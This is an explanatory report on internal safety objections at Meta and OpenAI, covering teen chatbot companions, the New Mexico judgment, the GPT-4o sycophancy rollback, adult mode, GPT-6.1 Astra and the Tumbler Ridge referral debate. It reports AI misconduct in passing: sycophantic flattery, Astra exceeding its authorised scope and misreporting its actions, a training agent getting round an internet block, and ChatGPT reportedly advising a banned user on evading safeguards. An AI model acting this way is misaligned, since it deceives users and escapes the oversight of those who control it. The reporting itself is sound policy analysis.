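In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it was "advisable or defensible" to create and market under-18 romantic companions for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block the product because "it sexualizes minors". They seem to have got what they wanted on this issue, at least in principle. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported that Mark Zuckerberg also thought adults should not have under-18 companions "for romance purposes".

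The same employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. That position still allowed romance that stopped short of explicit sex, and perhaps any conversation with a 17-year-old. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

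Staff then asked to let parents switch the chatbots off. In March 2024 an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". According to the same exchange, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation. He asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash.

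Torrez alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The documents in the filing include no message or memo from Zuckerberg, so the evidence about his views comes from what others said he had decided. Stone, the Meta spokesman, accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not get explicit chatbots and that adults should not create under-18 chatbots for romance.

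Stone is right about those two instructions, but they don't answer the complaint about parental controls. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative responded that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that Meta had announced further controls in October 2025. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until the new version was ready. The October announcement came about 19 months after the March 2024 exchange and promised something like what Meta's staff had wanted.

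By then journalists had made the risk public. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age, and that some played underage characters. In August Reuters published parts of Meta's written standards for chatbot behaviour, under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said the passage was an error and removed it. But Reuters also reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with the company's chief ethicist, had approved the standards, which allowed the kind of conversation that other staff had been warning about.

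If the March message is accurate, the people who asked for parental controls were overruled by Zuckerberg, who may not have been in the conversation. The phrase "Mark decision" contains no reason that they could have answered with evidence or a compromise, such as controls only for parents of under-16s. Most employees would also have found it awkward to check whether Zuckerberg had considered the question.

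### What the New Mexico court decided

The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the two phases of New Mexico's trial against Meta. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law through what it told young users, or failed to tell them, about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, the jurors had to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

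The jury therefore decided whether Meta had been honest about its platforms, not whether Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff or whether releasing the companions was unlawful in itself. A company that followed every recommendation from its staff could still lose such a case if it misled the public about the remaining risks.

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. This is an old legal category for things that harm a whole community, like smoke or polluted water. On 6 August he ruled that they were. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment, and to follow a list of requirements for five years.

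One requirement is that Meta prevent New Mexicans under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Biedscheid wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He considered such misuse foreseeable. That supports the safety staff's judgment, although he cited an outside expert on child exploitation and mentioned neither Sinha nor Davis.

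Torrez had also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the state's proposal would have let the monitor choose what to measure and what result was good enough. Meta must instead file a public report on its compliance every six months, and the state can ask for penalties if Meta falls short. Biedscheid left open the possibility of appointing a monitor later for any requirement that the parties keep bringing back to court.

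Even without a monitor, the order gives outsiders some control over future launches. Meta can't weaken the minimum protections for teenagers during the five years unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. The state must approve the new safety notices before users see them. Before changing its system for reporting child abuse material, Meta has to test the change and consult the national clearing house that receives the reports. The order gives Meta's safety staff no new authority, but they could now tell a product manager that removing a protection requires permission from the state or the court.

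The court did not restrict Meta's recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay videos. Biedscheid thought that restricting them could conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, and might harm Meta unfairly because its competitors were not in the case. Meta says it will appeal (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Torrez expects the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period is paused until the appeal ends.

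### Meta's automated risk reviews

At least some of the people who looked at Meta's companions before and around their release saw the danger. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features and other product changes.

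Until then, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review a project if it involves new risks or if the team wants more advice.

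Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. But according to the documents, Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

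There is a reasonable case for the change, because a large service makes thousands of small alterations, and an assessor who has to approve a new button colour has less time to review a chatbot. The weakness is that the product team supplies the answers. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

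Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta plans 1,000 launches and 30 of them carry a serious risk. The product teams recognise 20 of those risks and describe them in the questionnaire, so the system sends these launches to human reviewers along with 80 others. The teams behind the other 10 don't notice the risk, so their answers look harmless and the system instantly approves their launches, along with the remaining 890, without human review.

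An audit could find the dangerous launches, but a small one would probably miss them all. If auditors pick 5% of the 900 automated approvals at random, they will review 45 launches and have about a 40% chance of finding any of the 10 dangerous ones. They would do better to concentrate on products for teenagers or features that put strangers in touch, where a missed risk would do the most harm. They would also have to judge the product itself, because checking whether the software processed the questionnaire correctly would reveal nothing wrong.

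In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation took over work people had done. The cuts weaken the argument that automation lets reviewers spend more time on difficult cases. It is unclear whether automation has made launches more dangerous, since Meta doesn't appear to have published how often its audits reverse an instant approval.

The New Mexico case offers some evidence of the problems caused by removing people from a different kind of check. American online services send reports of child sexual abuse material to the national clearing house, which forwards them to the police. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state unit that investigates internet crimes against children, testified that about 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant before officers could look at the contents, because nobody at Meta had looked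 first. This saved Meta's reviewers time but made more work for the police and the judges who sign warrants. Talley described a majority of Meta's reports as "junk tips". The First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material that concerns New Mexico users before sending it.

### GPT-4o: testers against user ratings

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a company can give a metric more weight than its staff's objections. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes what happened. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.

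Before each update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with separate safety tests. Experienced staff also talked with the new version to see how it behaved. Finally, a small share of users received it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong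 call".

OpenAI finished rolling out the new version on 25 April. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because people tend to like being agreed with. If users approve of 700 out of 1,000 answers from the old version and 750 out of 1,000 from the new one, and the extra 50 come from people whose terrible ideas the chatbot praised, the score has risen because the model got worse. Testing it on ten million users would not have solved this, since it would only have measured approval more precisely.

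Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, testified in the New Mexico trial that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments when it could have measured what users valued over a longer period. Someone may enjoy an evening of flattery and, a month later, regret the decision it led to, but a short experiment would have ended by then.

OpenAI's hesitation is understandable. Testers probably find something odd about most new versions, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated before deciding. Testers could have collected the answers that bothered them, and someone could have written a few hundred prompts in which the user proposes a bad idea. Comparing how often the old and new versions agreed with the user would have taken far less time than building the model.

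Afterwards OpenAI changed its approval process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' judgment would be enough evidence, even when A/B results looked good. This gives testers much of the influence they had lacked. However, OpenAI did not explain who decides whether a tester's doubt is serious enough to block a launch, and the only detailed account of the episode is its own.

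### Adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. People inside and outside the company objected. When OpenAI briefed its own advisory board on wellbeing and AI in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. A phrase from the discussion, "sexy suicide coach", made headlines. The members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks.

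OpenAI was also having trouble with the software that estimates a user's age. Even a fairly accurate system could let in many children. If ten million minors used a chatbot and the software mistook 5% of them for adults, half a million minors would have access to the erotic mode without tricking anyone. The company could make the software stricter, but then more adults would have to prove their age, which many would resent for a feature of this kind.

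Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed adult mode. The company dismissed her in January, after a leave of absence. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that OpenAI accuses her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. TechSpot reports that her dismissal was said to be unrelated to any issue she had raised.

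The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. She opposed the product and then lost her job, but that doesn't prove retaliation, because an employee who objects to a launch can also be guilty of misconduct. Colleagues deciding whether to raise their own doubts didn't know the facts either, so some may have become more cautious even if OpenAI acted properly.

The advisers' vote did not end the project. OpenAI delayed adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely only in March 2026, the Financial Times reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to resistance from all three groups. It also reports that OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, earlier that week, after which a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed. OpenAI may have been abandoning side projects for business reasons, in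 which case the objections made adult mode an easy one to drop. The advisers had expertise but apparently no power to stop the launch, whereas investors could impose financial costs on the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to carry out longer tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

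The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission. It also used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and described its own actions inaccurately. If someone asks such a model to fix one file in a program, it might change five and report that it changed one, leaving the user little chance of noticing the other four.

Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less prone to "laziness", which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains as giving up when a task becomes difficult. But the persistence that makes a model useful on a long task can also lead it to work around a limit when it should stop and ask. A product team could easily have presented this persistence as an improvement.

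This time the safety staff had measurements. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model clearly failed a standard OpenAI had set in advance or executives looked at mixed results and decided against launching.

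After GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a rule that deception and unreliability can block a launch. It wrote the rule for problems like these, though Jain's comments in the coverage don't mention it.

The timing makes the decision harder to interpret. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later would have been hard to defend, even though it was not the model in that incident.

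The reports gave no new release date. Mint wrote that OpenAI was concentrating on safety and alignment before releasing Astra or later models. OpenAI had begun releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra to customers in September, so it still had a recent flagship to sell. Shelving the successor therefore probably cost OpenAI less than withdrawing its only new product would have.

### Why some objections counted

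The four decisions differ in who objected and what evidence they had.

| Decision | Who objected | Main evidence at the time | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's AI companions, 2024 | Senior safety and policy staff | Professional judgment about likely misuse | Some limits, but no parental controls until much later |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | An impression that the model was off | Release, then withdrawal within days |
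| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Staff, advisers and investors | Expert judgment and errors in age detection | Two delays, then indefinite shelving |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The safety systems team, as far as is known | Worse results on two evaluations | No release in October |

Seniority helped less than one might expect. Sinha and Davis led their fields at Meta, Clegg ranked above them, and Beiermeister was a vice president at OpenAI. They could get a hearing, but a chief executive's preference outweighed theirs, or at least other managers could invoke it against them. Zuckerberg settled the question of parental controls because he outranked everyone else at Meta.

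Measurement seems to have mattered more at OpenAI. In 2025 the company favoured good user ratings over testers' impressions, and in 2026 a safety team prevailed when it had poor test results to support its objection. But Meta's history shows that a company can measure a danger and still leave much of it in place. In June 2019 an internal Meta study of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts the app recommended to "groomers", adults who win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Seven years later, the First Judicial District Court still thought it necessary to order Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger. The court did credit Meta with significantly improving its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit.

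A measurement is harder to dismiss when the company has already agreed what result would stop a launch. Without that agreement, people who want to release can accept the number and dispute its importance. Before GPT-4o, an uneasy tester had to persuade OpenAI to give up an update that users liked. Under the later rule, she could at least argue that the company had promised to treat such doubts as a reason to wait. Meta's safety staff could point to no comparable promise in the messages Reuters quotes, so they had to argue that the product was indefensible and hope that leadership agreed.

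Companies faced outside pressure in every case where they gave way, and that pressure may explain their decisions better than either tests or rules. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters after two newspaper investigations and days before a trial. Investors had turned against adult mode by the time OpenAI dropped it, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of security incidents. The staff's work still mattered, because someone had to notice that Astra misreported its actions. Without the test results, OpenAI might have released it despite the bad publicity.

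It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had stopped a launch in an uneventful month because the model failed a test whose pass mark the company had published beforehand.

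## OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's investigators assess individual users, and the most serious step they can recommend is reporting a user to the police. In June 2025, some employees reportedly wanted the company to alert the police to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI banned her account but did not call the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in the town.

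### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days that June, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and warranted a referral to the police. The company shut the account but, O'Leary writes, "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

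The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the case. Some of them saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), based partly on material from her chat history, reports that she used the new account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. She said she had named "a famous real-world mall as the target" and herself as the attacker, but claimed that the scenario wasn't real. ChatGPT reportedly advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's safeguards in future. OpenAI has software to detect banned users who return, but it didn't detect her. O'Leary writes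 that the company found the second account only after she was publicly named as the attacker, and then told the police about it.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

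It is unclear how much OpenAI would have learned by watching the second account more closely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI said in a November court filing that her use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the last months, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. But Mother Jones reports that just before the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. Both claims could be true, and a reviewer who saw that question from a user OpenAI had already banned for violent content would have had good reason to worry.

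### Who decided against a referral

On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their allegations and the company's reply. British Columbia and the local school district sued on 21 September, and *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (Tom's Hardware) describes their complaint. By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

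| Account | What staff concluded | Who decided against a referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Leary for OpenAI, February 2026 | No credible and imminent planning | "We", with no person or team named |
| Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder | Some of about a dozen employees wanted to contact the police | Management |
| Complaints of 2 September, reported by Bond | The investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
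| Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in reply to those complaints | Not covered in the words Bond quotes | Not Lehane, and nobody else named |
| British Columbia, reported by Tom's Hardware | The reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral | OpenAI's leadership |
| Plaintiffs' claim, reported by McIntyre | Two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting Canadian authorities | OpenAI |

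Neither side disputes that software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI says it considered alerting the police. The two sides disagree about who made the decision and why, and the public still can't tell whether the investigators recommended a referral as a team or only some of them wanted one.

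The claim about Lehane is the most serious, because his team handles public relations and politics. Jay Edelson, the victims' lawyer, says Lehane was thinking about the fallout if the case became public. But the plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", so they can't yet prove it. Lehane is not a defendant. Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision or that the investigators report to him, and denies that political or public relations factors played any part.

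Kwon says the investigators and the legal department both report to him. He uses the present tense, so this may not have been true in June 2025. If it was, a disagreement between investigators and lawyers would have gone to him, and he has not said whether this one did. Who refused to call the police matters a great deal to the lawsuits, but less to whether the investigators had control, since no account gives them the final say.

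### A credible threat and an imminent one

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral to the police required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat is ordinarily considered credible if there is reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon. O'Leary writes that the newer criteria allow for users who don't mention "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, so the older ones probably gave those details a lot of weight. If Mother Jones is right, the banned account contained a target, but none of the published reports mentions a date.

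There are good reasons to require that a threat be imminent. The police can act quickly on a threat to attack tomorrow morning, but may be able to do little about a violent fantasy with no date. A strict test also protects novelists, and people who say terrible things when they are angry, from being reported. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, at a school rather than a mall, so OpenAI may well have applied its rule correctly.

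That would be a reason to change the rule. Someone can prepare an attack for months, and the police have more options early on. They can talk to the family, find out whether there are guns in the house, and look up earlier calls to the address. OpenAI's reviewers have only the messages, so a rule that requires them to establish that a threat is both credible and imminent leaves them to judge what the police are better able to determine. The Logic reported that Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, saw "systemic issues" in how OpenAI assessed credibility and imminence.

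The rule may also explain the disagreement inside the company. In British Columbia's account, the reviewers found a credible risk, and the leadership replied that the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for credible and imminent threats. Both groups could have read the messages the same way and disagreed only about whether a threat had to be imminent. If so, the decision can be explained without a public relations motive. Whoever put the word "imminent" into the rule would have largely decided the case in advance, just as whoever sets a fraud threshold decides the cases below it.

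### How many people a lower bar would report

The strongest argument for a high bar for calling the police is that almost nobody who writes about violence is going to attack anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot, and 50 of them are planning a serious attack and write about it. Software flags 45 of these planners, along with one in a thousand of the harmless users, which is 100,000 people. Reviewers read everything flagged and find a credible threat from 36 of the planners and 1,000 of the harmless users. Of those, only 9 planners and 36 harmless users also seem about to act.

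| Whom the company reports | Planners | Harmless users | Planners as a share of reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone the software flags | 45 | 100,000 | 0.04% |
| Everyone the reviewers find credible | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Only those who also seem about to act | 9 | 36 | 20% |

The odds that a random user is a planner are about 1 to 2 million. The software flags 90% of planners and 0.1% of harmless users, which makes it 900 times as likely to flag a planner, but planners are so rare that the odds for a flagged user are still only about 1 to 2,200. Reviewers then pass along 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users. That 80-fold difference improves the odds to about 1 to 28 for the users they pass along.

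A company that reported everyone in the first row would overwhelm the police with harmless cases. But the staff who wanted to report Van Rootselaar had already read her messages, so the fair comparison is between the second and third rows. Dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent adds 991 reports, of which 27 concern people planning attacks and 964 concern harmless people. That is about 36 harmless people for each additional planner. If the police then stopped a third of those 27 attacks, there would be about 107 mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if a mistaken report usually led to a phone call, but far fewer would if it usually led to armed officers at the door.

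This reply depends on the reviewers' skill. If they judged 5% of the harmless users to be credible threats instead of 1%, the 36 planners would be among 5,000 other people. The reviewers' skill is also hard to measure. When the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. The London police in Green's survey trusted their facial recognition software too much, and chatbot reviewers could make the same mistake.

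O'Leary's letter contains no figures for how many users the reviewers wanted to refer to the police each year, or how often the company refused. If there were a few dozen such cases, OpenAI could have referred them all with little harm to anyone else, but its caution would be easier to defend if there were tens of thousands.

### Privacy and mistaken visits

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect to be reported, some will keep those thoughts to themselves, and the chatbot will be unable to direct them to a helpline. An unexpected police visit may bring help to a teenager in distress, but it can also be frightening, and a confrontation with armed officers can get someone killed. In a country whose government jails its critics, a direct channel from an AI company to the police would endanger those critics.

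Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for transparency from AI companies rather than an obligation to report users. The two can go together, since a company could publish how many users it refers to the police and how many of those referrals the police find useful. Transparency alone would leave the company to decide whether to report each user.

British Columbia responds to the privacy argument by citing OpenAI's terms. Tom's Hardware reports that the privacy policy in force outside the EU and the United States in June 2025 allowed the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy therefore did not forbid calling the police, although permission to share data in some cases doesn't establish which cases qualify. OpenAI also had the user's name, email address and approximate location.

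OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations before the debate over whether to call the police. Letting a police officer read them too would add little to the loss of privacy, but it could have much greater consequences, because an officer can search a house or detain someone. The company could reduce that risk by sending only the messages that caused concern, and police could check their records before deciding whether to visit.

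### What OpenAI changed

In her letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its referral criteria more flexible and that experts in mental health and behaviour now help it assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the software used to detect violent activity. O'Leary writes that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if the account were discovered today. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort", according to The Logic.

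Some of this work seems to have begun before the shooting, since O'Leary writes that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were already in force by 10 February, OpenAI could have caught the case by applying them to its old files. She mentions no such search. In March, Solomon asked Altman to reassess whether each message OpenAI had flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

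OpenAI has said less about who decides whether to refer a case to the police. O'Leary says the outside experts "help" with difficult cases, and Kwon says the investigators and lawyers define and apply the standards. Neither says whether an investigator can make a referral without a manager's approval, or what happens when investigators and lawyers disagree. Altman apologised to the town in April and wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). He did not say who had made the decision.

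### Is there a duty to call?

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

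The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a transcript. But therapists have a duty because they learn of a danger that others can't see, and the reviewers were in the same position.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That argument is more relevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers encouraged the attack than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

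OpenAI had earlier asked for the cases to be heard in British Columbia, where it says many of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear OpenAI's motion on 17 December.

CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. The court was due to release the logs on 8 December. If they include the June 2025 messages, outsiders will be able to judge how alarming those were, but finding out who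 refused a referral will take internal records or testimony.

A law could settle the question for future cases. Eby asked for a national standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities, and Fraser warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not. In February, Canada was drafting an online harms law but had not decided whether it would cover chatbots, according to *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026). Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes involving their products. After her party lost power, she publicly urged the incoming government in November to continue both the province's lawsuit against OpenAI and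 the request to Ottawa, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this kind. A hosting service that learns of information suggesting a likely crime against someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime is not imminent. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

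Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people checking these safety systems are the ones who profit from them. A legal duty to report threats would help investigators in his old job, because a manager who refused a referral would have to consider the company's liability. But if the law punished companies only for missed cases, their safest course would be to report everyone the software flags, and the police would get something like the "junk tips" that Meta sent to investigators in New Mexico. A better rule might require reports only when trained reviewers find a threat credible, with no penalty for deciding in good faith that it is not.

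### What a ban could prevent

Banning Van Rootselaar's account was a poor response to the risk that she might shoot people, since she needed only a new account to continue using ChatGPT. A ban is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to write scams, because it makes the work harder. Van Rootselaar could also tell from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, while the reviewers could no longer track her.

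Better detection of returning users would have helped OpenAI enforce its ban. The province says OpenAI held the user's name and internet addresses for both accounts, so the software may have had enough information to connect them. But even a perfect ban would only have kept her off ChatGPT, and she could have planned the attack without it. The reviewers had to judge the risk of serious physical harm to others, and a referral to the police was the only step they could propose that might have reduced that risk. If they needed a manager's agreement to make one, they had very little control over that harm, even though they could control the use of the product.

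A referral might not have prevented the shooting. British Columbia's lawyers say one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but nobody has shown what the RCMP would have done with the information in June 2025, or whether any police action then would still have had an effect the following February.

A company can also reasonably want a second opinion before it takes a step it can't undo, and another trained investigator could provide one. If both investigators found the threat credible, the referral would go ahead unless a named executive stopped it and gave a reason in writing. Under this rule, everyone involved in the Tumbler Ridge case would now know who stopped the referral.

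### The four questions, for the investigators

OpenAI's investigators could read the flagged conversations in full, which gave them far more context than a TikTok moderator gets from half a minute of video. But they could not see whether the user owned a gun or was known to the police, and nobody showed them the second account.

OpenAI's investigators could ban a user and recommend a referral to the police. It is not publicly known whether they had any say in the wording of the referral rule. OpenAI now promises to consult outside experts on the criteria, and Kwon describes the investigators as helping to define them, so the investigators may have more influence on the rule than they did before.

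OpenAI kept the ban in place, but Van Rootselaar got around it. The plaintiffs say the investigators recommended calling the police. If so, OpenAI did not follow the recommendation, and it has published no internal record of the reasons.

There is no report that OpenAI punished anyone for urging a referral. But an investigator who still disagreed with the decision could have gone to the RCMP alone only by disclosing a user's private messages without the company's permission. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say they were really fired for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies. Either way, an investigator who considered calling the police on her own would have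 to expect the same accusation.

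## What European and British law requires of moderation and compliance staff

An investigator at OpenAI or a fraud analyst at Meta can usually object only through whatever procedure the company has set up. European and British lawmakers have started to prescribe parts of that procedure. The most detailed rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which covers online services that people in the EU use.

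The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 23 platforms and two search engines that had to undergo a yearly audit as of 2025. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X are among them.

### The compliance officer

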